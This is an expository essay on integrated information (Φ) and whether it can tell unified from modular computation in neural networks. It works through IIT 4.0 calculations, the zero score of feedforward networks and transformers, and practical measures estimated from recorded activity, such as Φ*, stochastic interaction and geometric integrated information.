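# Integrated information (Φ) as a test of whether a neural network's internal computation is unified or modular

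## What the question means and what a good test would have to do

Integrated information, or Φ (phi), measures how far a system works as one whole. It is the information that the state of the whole system gives about the system's own past or future beyond what its parts give separately, measured at the split into parts that makes this surplus smallest. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced it in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), but calculating it requires only parts whose states change over time, such as the units of an artificial neural network. Φ might therefore also measure how a network organises its computation. It would be high if the computation is unified and near zero if it is divided into modules, which are groups of units that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest.

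A unit in a neural network adds up its inputs, weighted by connection strengths that training has adjusted, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. When a network learns two unrelated tasks, training sometimes gives each task its own group of units and sometimes spreads both tasks over all of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 small cognitive tasks and looked closely at two with no shared computation. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. With softplus, a function that flattens negative input towards zero, 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks. With tanh, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1, only 30% did, and most units contributed about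 equally to both.

Whether a network is unified or modular affects how researchers can study it. If it divides into modules, they can study them one at a time. Béna and Goodman (2025) point out in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that damage to one module leaves the others working, and that critical points of failure are easier to spot. If the network does not divide, an account of any one group of units will leave out part of that group's function.

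A single number would also let researchers compare different networks, or the same network at different stages of training. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) made a similar comparison with their own score in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained a network on five arithmetic rules, with a penalty that pushed it to use few connections. The network had three hidden layers (a layer is a set of units that takes its input from the set before it). Their score rises as each important weight comes to serve a single rule. Between 1,000 and 5,000 rounds of training, the deepest hidden layer's median score rose from 0.516 to 0.883, while the first layer stayed largely shared among the rules. Without the penalty, the deepest layer's score ended at 0.277.

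But this score and the comparison of softplus with tanh both require a list of the network's tasks, and nobody has a complete list for a large language model. Φ is appealing here mainly because it requires only the units' activity or the rule by which one state leads to the next, and because the split at which it is smallest would also show where the network divides into parts.

### Three senses of "modular"

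A network can be modular in its wiring, with dense connections inside groups and sparse ones between them. It can be modular in its statistics, so that the activity of one group carries little information about the activity of another. Or it can be modular in its function, so that damage to one group impairs one ability and spares a second, while damage to another group does the reverse. Neuroscientists call that pattern a double dissociation, and Saha and colleagues treat it as the gold standard.

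A network can be modular in its statistics but unified in its function, or the reverse, even when the wiring between its units is the same. Two toy networks illustrate this, each with two unconnected units, a and b. In the first, each unit receives its own fair coin flip, and the correct output is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match (exclusive or, or XOR). The activities of a and b are independent, yet silencing either unit by holding it at 0 reduces the output's accuracy to chance, 50%. In the second, both units receive the same coin flip. Unit a drives an output that reports the coin, and unit b drives another that reports its opposite. The two activities are perfectly correlated, but silencing a ruins only the first output.

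Trained networks show a similar gap between wiring and function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a recurrent network, one whose units feed their activity back into the network at the next time step. It had two groups of 100 units, and each group saw its own handwritten digit. The task was to name one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or even alike, so only a single bit had to cross between the groups. If h is the activity of one group, g that of the other and x the input to the first, the update is

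h(t) = tanh(A·x + B·h(t−1) + C·g(t−1) + constants).

The matrix C holds the connections between groups, and the experimenters set the fraction p of them that existed. Q, a standard index of wiring modularity, then equals (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]. It ranges from 0, when every connection between groups is present, to 0.5, when none are.

At Q = 0.35, with roughly 18% of the possible cross-connections present, the groups showed little or no specialisation in their own digit. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections left. The same researchers' 2025 experiments, with smaller groups of 25 units, again found only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4. These are toy networks, but they show that groups can be structurally distinct without specialising much. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that some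 trained image classifiers have stronger weights within clusters of units than between them, but that alone does not establish that the clusters do separate jobs.

Φ has no term for tasks. It depends on how states follow one another, which puts it closer to wiring and statistics than to function. Only experiments can settle whether it agrees with damage tests.

### From a coin flip to the weakest link

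Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die, another of Tononi's examples, has about 2.59 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). Two fair coins have 0 bits of mutual information if they are independent and 1 bit if they always match. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, describe an intermediate case in which both coins land heads 40% of the time, both land tails 40%, and each of the two mismatched outcomes occurs 10%. Each coin is fair on its own, and their mutual information is about 0.28 bits.

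In XOR, either input alone gives 0 bits about the output, but the two inputs together give 1 bit. Information that is available only from several sources jointly is called synergy. Redundancy is information that each source carries on its own, as when two units store the result of the same coin flip.

Φ applies the same idea to a system and its own future. Time-delayed mutual information, I(X(t); X(t+1)), measures how much knowing a system's state at one time helps predict its state a fixed number of steps later, here one step. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system of two binary units. At each step, unit 1 takes the XOR of both units' previous values, and unit 2 takes the result of a fresh coin flip. The time-delayed mutual information for the whole system is 1 bit, because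 the previous pair of values determines unit 1's next value. Unit 1's previous value alone doesn't help predict its next value, because that also depends on unit 2's previous value, which was a coin flip. Unit 2's previous value doesn't help predict its next value either, because each flip is independent. The total for the separate units is therefore 0 bits, 1 bit less than for the whole system.

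A system also scores exactly 1 bit if unit 2 copies unit 1's previous value and unit 1 is set by a fresh coin flip. The score measures the amount of integration but doesn't identify the kind. If both units hold the same value and keep it, plain subtraction gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 because it counts the shared bit twice. Much of the later work on practical measures is an attempt to deal with this redundancy.

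Larger systems raise the question of where to cut. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, consider four units in two unconnected pairs, where the members of each pair copy each other. The whole generates 4 bits. Cut between the pairs, and each pair generates 2 bits on its own, so the surplus is 0. Cut through both pairs instead, leaving one member of each on either side, and the surplus is 4 bits. Clearly this system is two separate things and the right answer is 0. That is why Φ uses the minimum information partition, the split across which the least information is integrated, which Tononi called the informational "weakest link". His best-known illustration is a camera sensor with a million light detectors. It can register a million bits, but the detectors do not interact, so someone could cut the chip into individual detectors without changing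 the camera's performance. (Finding the weakest link means searching over splits, whose number explodes as the system grows.)

All of this requires comparing a system's state at one time with its state at a later time, which is possible in a recurrent network. Most language models, however, are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a further block of units then processes each position separately. Within one pass, activity runs only from earlier layers to later ones. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to treat successive layers or successive tokens as the steps in time.

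### A measure of dynamics, whatever consciousness is

Tononi proposed that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information, and his integrated information theory remains divisive. In *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues separate two versions of it. The strong version identifies consciousness with maxima of integrated information in any physical system. Researchers using the weak version look for measurable quantities that accompany aspects of consciousness and help explain them, so far only in brains and other neural systems. A reply, *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* (2023), objected that this weak version may be too weak, and that attempts to test the theory itself with compromise measures deserve their own category.

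Scoring a network for modularity requires less than either version. Balduzzi and Tononi already suggested that their notion could help characterise computational systems regardless of its relevance to consciousness. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity*, argue for this "pragmatic" use and apply it to coupled oscillators and cellular automata. They read Φ as a bound on how much better one can predict the future from the whole state than from the parts separately, which holds whether or not the theory of consciousness is true.

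Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that the measures people compute from recorded data are proxies for Φ, not approximations to it. An approximation has a bound on its error, but no such bound links these measures to exact Φ, which is not well-defined for systems whose next state depends on more than the present one. The theory therefore doesn't validate a practical measure, which has to be tested on systems whose structure is already known.

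### Four requirements

The score should fall when modules are deliberately built into a network. For example, removing some of the links between two groups of units in a simulated network should lower the integration measured between them. A measure can't be assumed to pass this test. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six measures on simulated networks of eight nodes, and no two agreed consistently across all the analyses. A fall in the score is also not enough to show modularity. Balduzzi and Tononi found that neither strictly modular nor homogeneous systems can reach high values, because the former lack integration and the latter lack information. A low score might therefore mean that the network has separate modules or that its units all do the same thing.

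A good test should also be computable for networks of realistic size. Balduzzi and Tononi worked with a dozen elements or fewer. The small arithmetic network of Shi and colleagues has 900 hidden units, and a single layer of a language model can have thousands.

A good test's result should also not depend on arbitrary choices. According to Barrett and colleagues, the output of the theory's algorithm depends on how one divides the system into components, how long a time step one takes, and what counts as a component's state. Balduzzi and Tononi give an example in which the choice of components changes the result. They describe a system of two components, each with 2ⁿ possible states, where one copies the other, and this system integrates n bits. If each component is in fact made of n binary elements wired in separate pairs, treating those elements as the components gives 0 bits for the same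 system.

A version of this problem arises in trained networks. In the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, silencing individual units gave a double-dissociation index of 0.00. The index rose to 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space, which made each direction a mix of many units, and to 0.47 after a more general linear change of coordinates. The networks had modules that did not line up with single units, so a Φ that treats single units as its elements might well miss them. Some sensitivity to scale is legitimate, since a system can be integrated over long intervals and not short ones. But the ranking of two networks should not depend on any choice that a reasonable analyst could have made differently.

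Finally, the score should add information beyond that given by simpler statistics, such as the average correlation between units or the time-delayed mutual information of the whole. Oscillator simulations by Mediano and colleagues offer some evidence that Φ can do this. As they lengthened the time step, time-delayed mutual information fell while their version of Φ rose, so the two were not measuring the same thing. Their Φ also peaked in a much narrower range of settings than an entropy measure did. However, flipping 5% of the recorded bits could remove 70% of its value, although the main peak stayed in place. The same comparison still has to be made on trained networks. If a plain correlation matrix ranks a set of networks in the same order as Φ does, there is little reason to compute Φ.

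## What exact Φ says about artificial networks

Exact Φ is the quantity that integrated information theory itself defines. It is calculated from the rule for how each state of a system leads to the next, not from recorded activity. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the current formulas, and a network of two units is enough to show how they work.

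### A calculation with two units

Call the units A and B, and let each be either on or off. At every step B copies A's previous state without error, while A copies B's previous state and gets it right 75% of the time. An experimenter sets the pair to each of its four states in turn and notes the chance that each unit is on one step later. The result is the transition table:

| State now | Chance that A is on next | Chance that B is on next |
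|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | 25% | 0% |
| A on, B off | 25% | 100% |
| A off, B on | 75% | 0% |
| A on, B on | 75% | 100% |

The theory gives all four starting states equal weight, even if the network would rarely visit some of them when left alone.

Suppose both units are on now. The likeliest next state is that both are on again, with probability 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Averaged over all four starting states, that outcome has a probability of only 0.25. The information that the present state specifies about the future is therefore

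0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.19.

The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of the outcome above chance. The factor in front lowers the score when the outcome remains uncertain. Because of that factor, the theory uses "ibits" (intrinsic bits) instead of ordinary bits. The same calculation applies to the past. There is a 75% chance that both units were also on one step earlier, which again gives 1.19 ibits.

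The experimenter then cuts a connection by replacing its signal with a fair coin flip, and recalculates the probability that both units will be on at the next step. The loss is 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / the new probability).

| Connections cut | Probability after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A to B | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.59 |

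The weakest split is the one with the smallest loss per connection, which here is the cut from B to A, the unreliable link. In larger systems, the loss is divided by the number of connections the cut could sever, so that the weakest split isn't always the one that separates a single unit. The loss is also calculated on the past side, and the smaller of the two values is the system integrated information, written φs. The two values are equal for this pair, so its φs is 0.44 ibits.

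The search then covers every subset of a network's units. The subset with the highest φs counts as a "complex", a whole in its own right, and the search repeats on the remaining units. In the example, neither unit affects itself, so each has a φs of 0 alone and the pair is the complex.

In version 4.0 of the theory, capital Φ is a separate quantity, the sum of the irreducible causes and effects that the complex's subsets specify and the overlaps among them. In the example, each unit has a cause and an effect in the other unit, and these overlap. This gives four terms of 0.44, so Φ is about 1.75 ibits.

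φs is more useful than Φ for testing unity, as two six-unit networks from Albantakis and colleagues illustrate. In the first, a ring, each unit copies the one before it. In the second, a lattice, units with different connections share some of their inputs and outputs. Each network forms a single complex, but Φ is 7.65 ibits for the ring and 11,452 for the lattice. The gap mostly reflects how many subsets of units have their own causes and effects, not how hard each network is to divide.

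The search for complexes can also recover modules. When Albantakis and colleagues weakly linked three strongly connected pairs of units, the search identified each pair as a separate complex. In a less clear-cut network of six units, the whole had a φs of 0.15 and a subset of four units had 0.27. Only the subset counts as a complex under the theory, although the researchers describe the whole as highly integrated when seen from outside. Both values would be useful to someone studying modularity.

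### Versions, software and cost

Many published values come from version 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi introduced in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). That version defines Φ as the distance between descriptions of the system before and after the cut. Each description lists everything that the system's subsets specify about its past and future. Version 4.0 replaced that distance with the ibit measure, allowed splits into more than two parts, added the overlaps, and separated φs from Φ, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

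PyPhi is the standard software for computing Φ. In *PyPhi* (2017), Mayner, Marshall and colleagues demonstrate it on three logic gates, using version 3.0 of integrated information theory. Unit A is on if B or C was on at the previous step, B is on if both A and C were, and C is on if exactly one of A and B was. When only A is on, Φ is 1.92, and the cut that makes the least difference removes the connections from A and B to C.

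Mayner and colleagues estimate that the computing time for n units grows on the order of n × 53ⁿ. The formula gives the rate of growth, not an exact number of operations, but it comes to about 32 million for 4 units and about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ for 10 units, some 55 billion times as much. On 32 processor cores, their runs on rings of three, five and seven units took about 1 second, 16 seconds and 2.75 hours. An approximation that considers only cuts isolating a single unit shortened the seven-unit run to about 38 minutes, but it can overestimate Φ. The practical limit is 10 to 12 units. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes a typical example as having three to six units.

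Trained networks are far too large for an exact calculation of Φ. The arithmetic network of Shi and colleagues, with its 900 hidden units, would have 2⁹⁰⁰ states (roughly 10²⁷¹) even if each unit could only be on or off. An engineer can read the update rule off the architecture, but the search through states, subsets and splits is infeasible.

Recordings don't solve this problem either, because a recorded run covers only the states the network happened to visit. Mayner and colleagues also warn that a table estimated from recordings may violate two of the method's assumptions: that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, and that, given the present state, the units update independently of each other.

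### Why a feedforward network scores zero

Exact Φ has a more basic problem that unlimited computing power would not solve. It is zero for any system that is not strongly connected. A system is strongly connected if a path leads from every unit to every other unit. Mayner and colleagues prove this result for version 3.0, and it still holds in version 4.0. If a system is not strongly connected, its units can be divided into two groups, X and Y, with no connections from X to Y. The calculation allows one-way cuts, so it can cut from X to Y. That cut removes no connections and leaves the transition table unchanged, so the loss is zero, which is the lowest any split can give.

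In a feedforward network, activity runs only from earlier layers to later ones. If X is the last layer and Y is everything before it, the score is zero, however thoroughly the layers mix their inputs. This holds even if every unit depends on every unit in the layer before and the output is the XOR of all the inputs, which no proper subset of them can predict.

Exact Φ also differs here from the simpler surplus based on time-delayed mutual information. In the earlier pair, where unit 1 computes an XOR and unit 2 is set by a coin flip, the surplus is 1 bit but exact Φ is 0 because unit 2 receives no input from unit 1.

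A single forward pass of a transformer is feedforward in this sense, so its Φ is zero whether training has sorted the attention heads into separate modules or spread every task across all of them. Exact Φ therefore cannot detect modules built into such a network.

### Feeding the output back in

A chatbot runs one pass for every token it produces, and the program adds each new token to the input of the next pass. If the token counts as a unit, a path leads from the last layer back to the first, and the proof that Φ is zero no longer applies.

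The loop is narrow, though, because anything that travels from later layers back to earlier ones has to pass through the choice of token. One of the six-unit networks of Albantakis and colleagues has a similar bottleneck, a single unit through which the other five interact, and its largest complex contains only two units. That network is small and its connections are highly redundant, so it is an analogy at best, but it suggests that a loop through one token does not necessarily unite the whole network.

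The theory's proponents would measure the computer's physical circuits rather than the diagram. Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) that a simulated brain lacks real cause–effect power, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer. On this view, feeding tokens back changes the program but not the chip's wiring, so it cannot determine the result.

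The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the Φ of zero for a single pass. A chip that runs a feedforward network contains clocks, registers and other circuits with loops, so its Φ may differ from the network diagram's.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) designed a small stored-program computer that exactly simulates a target network of four binary units. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The computer has 117 units, holds the target's transition table as its program and takes eight updates to compute each of the target's steps. The target forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size, but the computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and divides into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

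The researchers then had the computer simulate a different four-unit network. The target's causal structure changed substantially, but the computer's stayed simple and much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger components did not make the two structures match either. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to know how a program organises its work, because the score depended on the machine's design and hardly at all on what the machine was computing.

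### Same behaviour, different Φ

Networks that behave identically can score differently even without a computer in between. Albantakis and colleagues describe three networks that all count eight inputs and then switch on an output, as an electronic tollbooth might count coins. Each has three internal binary units and steps through eight states in the same cycle. They differ only in how the units interact, and therefore in which on-off pattern represents each count. The first has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the second 3.64, although φs is 2 for both. The third has a φs of 0 because one unit drives the other two but receives no input from them.

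Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi compared a recurrent network with a feedforward network that gave the same outputs over at least four time steps. The feedforward network used chains of extra units to pass earlier states forward, so later units could combine them without feedback. Only the recurrent network formed a complex, and it did so in every state.

This possibility is the basis of the unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019 as an objection to the theory of consciousness. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects report or do. For any recurrent system, one can in principle construct a feedforward system that reports and does the same things. Such experiments could not tell the two systems apart, even though only the recurrent one is conscious according to the theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or untestable. Albantakis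 and colleagues, who defend the theory, agree that a feedforward system can reproduce the behaviour of any discrete recurrent one, but they conclude that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness.

The argument is much weaker as an objection to a modularity score. A probe of a network's internals should be able to distinguish between systems that behave alike. The softplus and tanh networks of Saha and colleagues learned the same tasks but differed in how much their units specialised, and a modularity measure that didn't reflect this difference would be useless. Researchers also don't have to infer modularity from behaviour alone, because they can run damage tests.

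But some differences in exact Φ are hard to defend in this way. Suppose an engineer copies a recurrent network that runs for ten steps into ten layers, one for each step, with the same weights in every layer, as programmers routinely do when they train such networks. Each activation in the original appears in one of the layers with the same value, and silencing a unit throughout the run has the same effect as silencing its ten copies. The two networks are equally modular by any functional test, yet the original may have a positive φs and the copy must have zero.

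A defender could correctly answer that the wiring has changed, because no unit in the copy can influence its own later state. This matters to anyone who cares about physical feedback. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, places a system's computation and its intrinsic causal structure at separate levels of description. Exact Φ measures causal structure, but whether a network splits its tasks among different groups of units is a question about its computation. The ten-layer copy shows that an answer at one level need not hold at the other.

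An analyst can apply the formulas to the diagram of a small recurrent network, even though the theory's proponents insist on applying them to hardware. The result would describe how strongly the units in the diagram act on one another in both directions, which is a legitimate thing to measure. It would not cover feedforward networks, whose units act in only one direction.

### Is the number unique?

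Critics also argue that exact Φ does not always have a definite value. Barrett and Mediano raised this objection for systems with memory in 2019, and Barrett and colleagues restate it. The calculation has to predict how one part of a system will evolve when the state of the rest is random. If the future also depends on earlier states, the prediction requires an assumption about the whole history. Assuming that all histories are equally likely does not always help, because the answer may not converge as the history gets longer. Barrett and colleagues add that the method needs equal weights for all states, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity without firm limits.

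Artificial networks avoid part of this problem. In a simple recurrent network, the current activations and the input determine the next activations, so there is no hidden memory if the analyst includes every unit. Hidden memory returns when the analyst follows only some of the units, because the rest carry traces of the past. Continuous activations may be bounded, as with tanh, or have no upper bound, as with softplus.

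The other form of the charge concerns ties, and it applies even to small binary systems. For each group of units, version 3.0 finds the set of units whose past the group specifies most irreducibly, and does the same for the future. Sometimes several sets tie for the highest score but have different probability distributions, and the system's Φ depends on those distributions. For one AND gate and one OR gate connected to each other, critics found 83 possible values of Φ, including zero. Software that keeps the first tied set it finds will report only one of these values.

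Version 4.0 adds explicit rules for resolving ties. If several causes or effects of the whole system tie, the theory selects the one with the most integrated information. If several splits tie for the smallest loss per connection, it selects the one with the largest total loss. If overlapping sets of units tie for the highest φs, it skips them and selects the next-best set that is unique. Φ is also now a sum of scores instead of a distance between distributions, which removes the way ties previously caused most of their problems.

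These rules produce a single value of φs, but a small change in the network can sometimes change that value a lot. If units A and B copy each other perfectly and both are on, cutting one connection loses 1 ibit and cutting both loses 2. Both splits lose 1 ibit per connection, so they tie, and the rule selects the one with the larger total, which makes φs 2. If A instead makes one error in every hundred copies, the tie disappears, cutting the connection into A becomes the weakest split, and φs drops by about half, to 0.98. The perfect symmetry that causes such ties is common in hand-built logic circuits and rarer in trained networks, but anyone who ranks small networks by φs should check whether a tie has decided the order.

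## How integration is estimated from recorded activity

Exact Φ depends on how a system would respond to every state that an experimenter could put it in. Practical measures use only the states that the system visits during a recording, a change that Barrett and Seth (2011) made in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*. The analyst therefore needs a long recording instead of a transition table with a row for every possible state. Activations can take any value, because the calculation no longer gives equal weight to every possible state, which is a problem when there are infinitely many. The next state can also depend on more than the present one.

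Barrett and Seth distinguish practical measures, which reflect what a system has done, from exact Φ, which reflects what it could do. If two binary units copy each other perfectly and both start on, they stay on forever. A recording then contains a single state, so there is no uncertainty to reduce, and every practical measure is zero. The exact φs of the same pair is 2 ibits, because its calculation includes what would happen if one of the units were off. Because practical measures describe a network's dynamics rather than its mechanism, a trained network's score depends on its inputs as well as its weights. A connection that matters only for inputs missing from the recording adds nothing to the score.

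In less extreme cases, the two approaches can agree closely. Barrett and Seth compared them on nine simulated networks of eight units, after adapting Balduzzi and Tononi's older measure to continuous activity. Two networks had identical values under both approaches, and most of the others had similar ones. But one network had a value of 0.36 bits from its observed states and 0.18 bits from imposed ones, because the two calculations produced different splits of the network.

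The statistics of the recorded activity must stay the same throughout (stationarity), because the analyst pools every moment into one estimate. The activity must also include some randomness, since Barrett and Seth note that their measure is not defined for deterministic systems. A trained network's update rule is usually deterministic, so the variation has to come from changing inputs or from noise that the analyst adds.

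### Estimates from covariances

With more than a few units, a recording is rarely long enough to show how often each joint state occurs. Most researchers therefore assume that the activity is Gaussian, meaning that the units jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. The only statistics they then need are covariances, which measure how much each pair of units varies together. Write X for the state of the whole system at one time and X′ for its state one step later. The time-delayed mutual information is

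I(X;X′) = ½ log₂ [det Σ(X′) / det Σ(X′|X)].

Here Σ(X′) is the covariance matrix of the next state, and Σ(X′|X) is the covariance matrix of the errors in the best linear prediction of that state from the present one. The determinant, det, measures overall spread. For a single unit whose successive values have correlation r, the formula reduces to −½ log₂(1 − r²).

The same formula is still useful when the data are not Gaussian. It no longer gives the true mutual information, but it still compares the size of the prediction errors with the size of the original variation. Barrett and Seth gave their nine networks exponentially distributed noise, which is strongly skewed, and found roughly the same scores as with Gaussian noise. This supports using the approximation for linear networks like theirs, but doesn't establish that it works for networks whose units respond nonlinearly.

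### Two ways to subtract the parts

Suppose that an analyst has already chosen a split into two parts, with present states M₁ and M₂ and next states M₁′ and M₂′. The most direct measure is the surplus from the coin examples, which researchers call whole-minus-sum integrated information:

I(X;X′) − I(M₁;M₁′) − I(M₂;M₂′).

This measure cannot exceed the time-delayed mutual information, because it is that information minus quantities that are never negative. It has a closed form for Gaussian data, since each term can be computed from a ratio of determinants. But it can fall below zero, as it did for the two units that held the same value. If N units are identical and the split separates all of them, the result is (1 − N) times the information that one unit carries about its future, so each extra copy lowers the score.

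An alternative uses uncertainty instead of information. H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains about A once B is known. Stochastic interaction is the extra uncertainty that comes from working back from the next state to the present one separately for each part:

H(M₁|M₁′) + H(M₂|M₂′) − H(X|X′).

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* notes that the mathematician Nihat Ay had already defined this quantity in work unrelated to the theory of consciousness. The quantity has a closed form for Gaussian data. In a stationary recording, predicting the future from the present state gives the same total as inferring the past from it.

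With imposed states, the two formulas give the same number. Equal weights make the units independent of one another at the starting time, so the entropy of the whole equals the sum of the entropies of its parts. In a recording, the units are usually correlated, and the formulas come apart by exactly the amount of that correlation:

stochastic interaction = whole-minus-sum + I(M₁;M₂).

The extra term is the mutual information between the two parts at the same moment. It prevents stochastic interaction from going negative, but it also allows it to exceed the time-delayed mutual information, which should be its upper limit. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme case. Two units have no connections, not even to themselves, and receive noise with a correlation of 0.9. Their past gives no information about their future,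 so the time-delayed mutual information is 0, but their stochastic interaction is about 1.20 bits.

Barrett and Seth found that the two measures behaved alike in all nine of their networks, and they treated stochastic interaction as a viable alternative. However, every unit in those simulations received its own independent noise, and the two measures diverge when units share noise.

### Two units with shared noise

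Oizumi and colleagues used a system of two units to show this, and Mediano and colleagues later ran all their measures on it. At each step, both units take 0.4 times the sum of their previous values, plus noise:

x₁(t+1) = 0.4 [x₁(t) + x₂(t)] + e₁
x₂(t+1) = 0.4 [x₁(t) + x₂(t)] + e₂

Each noise term has variance 1, and the correlation between them is c. Changing c leaves the connections as they were.

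Adding the two equations gives s(t+1) = 0.8 s(t) + e₁ + e₂, where s is the sum of the units. Subtracting them gives the difference between the units, e₁ − e₂, which is new at every step and unpredictable, so all the predictable information is in the sum. Raising c makes the sum vary more, but the correlation between its successive values stays at 0.8. The time-delayed mutual information is therefore −½ log₂(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.737 bits for any value of c.

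To subtract the parts' contribution, we need each unit's variance and its covariance with its own next value. The sum of the two units has variance 2(1 + c)/0.36, and their difference has variance 2(1 − c). Adding these variances and dividing by four gives the variance of one unit. Its covariance with its own next value is 0.2 times the variance of the sum. The remaining steps use the formulas above.

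| Quantity | c = 0 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each unit | 1.889 | 2.689 |
| Correlation of a unit with its own next value | 0.588 | 0.785 |
| Correlation between the units at the same time | 0.471 | 0.963 |
| Whole system's information about its future (bits) | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Units' information about their own futures, added (bits) | 0.613 | 1.382 |
| **Whole-minus-sum (bits)** | **0.124** | **−0.645** |
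| Same-time mutual information (bits) | 0.181 | 1.888 |
| **Stochastic interaction (bits)** | **0.305** | **1.243** |

The two measures move in opposite directions because they treat shared information differently. As c rises, the units' signals become nearly identical. Each unit then closely tracks the sum, so it predicts its own future almost as well as the pair would. Whole-minus-sum subtracts that shared prediction twice and turns negative once c passes about 0.15. Stochastic interaction adds back the same-time mutual information, which grows faster than the double subtraction.

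Most of the increase in stochastic interaction comes from the noise correlation rather than the connections. At c = 0.9, about 1.198 of the 1.243 bits would remain if the coupling were removed. Only 0.045 bits come from using each unit to help predict the other.

In a trained network, the "noise" could be an input that two modules share. Stochastic interaction could then be high even if the modules never communicate. Whole-minus-sum can err in the opposite direction and be negative for units that strongly influence each other.

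### Decoding the past with the wrong model

Oizumi and colleagues argued that a measure of integrated information should never be negative or exceed the information in the whole system. They designed Φ* (phi star) to meet both conditions.

Suppose an analyst sees the later state X′ and wants to recover the earlier state X. The best method uses p(X′|X), the true probability of the later state given each possible earlier one. A mismatched decoder instead uses a simplified model that treats the parts as independent:

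q(X′|X) = p(M₁′|M₁) × p(M₂′|M₂).

The information that this decoder can recover is I*, and Φ* is the loss, I(X;X′) − I*. The formula for I*, which comes from the theory of communication over noisy channels, is the largest value over β of

Σ p(X,X′) log₂ q(X′|X)^β − Σ p(X′) log₂ [Σ p(X) q(X′|X)^β].

The first sum runs over all pairs of earlier and later states. The second runs over later states, and the sum inside its brackets runs over earlier ones. β sets how much weight the decoder gives the evidence. At β = 0 the evidence has no weight and the expression is 0, so I*, its maximum over β, cannot be negative. I* also cannot exceed the true time-delayed mutual information, because decoding with a wrong model cannot extract more information than decoding with the right one. Φ*, the difference between the two, therefore lies between 0 and the time-delayed mutual information.

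β also deals with the double counting that makes whole-minus-sum negative. If two parts are identical, a decoder that treats them as independent counts the same evidence twice. Oizumi and colleagues prove that the best β in this case is exactly ½, which cancels the duplication. The decoder then loses nothing, and Φ* is 0.

The two-unit system comes close to this case as c rises. With independent noise, the best β is about 0.88 and Φ* is 0.212 bits. At c = 0.9, the best β falls to about 0.55 and Φ* to 0.002 bits. Φ* stays within its limits but nearly vanishes, even though neither unit's connections have changed. This happens because Φ* measures how much information a decoder loses by ignoring the interactions, and that loss is tiny when the two units are near copies of each other.

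For Gaussian data, an explicit formula exists for each value of β but not for Φ* itself, so a computer has to search for the best β. The search is easy because the curve has a single peak. Mediano and colleagues report that the Gaussian formula in the original paper was incorrect. They derived a replacement and checked it against numerical integration. Because the original simulations match theirs, they conclude that the mistake is in the written formula and not in the published curves.

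### Cutting the links but keeping the shared noise

Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, compares the observed dynamics with the nearest dynamics in which the links between parts are absent. In the comparison model, the next state of each part may depend only on that part's own present state:

q(M₁′|X) = q(M₁′|M₁) and q(M₂′|X) = q(M₂′|M₂).

Φ_G is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), between the observed probabilities p and any model q that satisfies this condition. The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

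*Geometry of Information Integration* (Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi, 2017) shows that stochastic interaction and Φ* are also distances of this kind, but to different sets of models. The models for stochastic interaction have neither links between the parts nor correlated noise. Removing both moves the model at least as far from the full system as removing the links alone, so stochastic interaction is never smaller than Φ_G.

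Φ_G can't exceed the time-delayed mutual information, which is the distance to the nearest model in which the past gives no information about the future. The models for Φ_G include all models of that type, so the nearest one can't be farther away. The models for stochastic interaction exclude those with correlated noise, so stochastic interaction can exceed the time-delayed mutual information. Whole-minus-sum can be negative, so it isn't a distance to any set of models.

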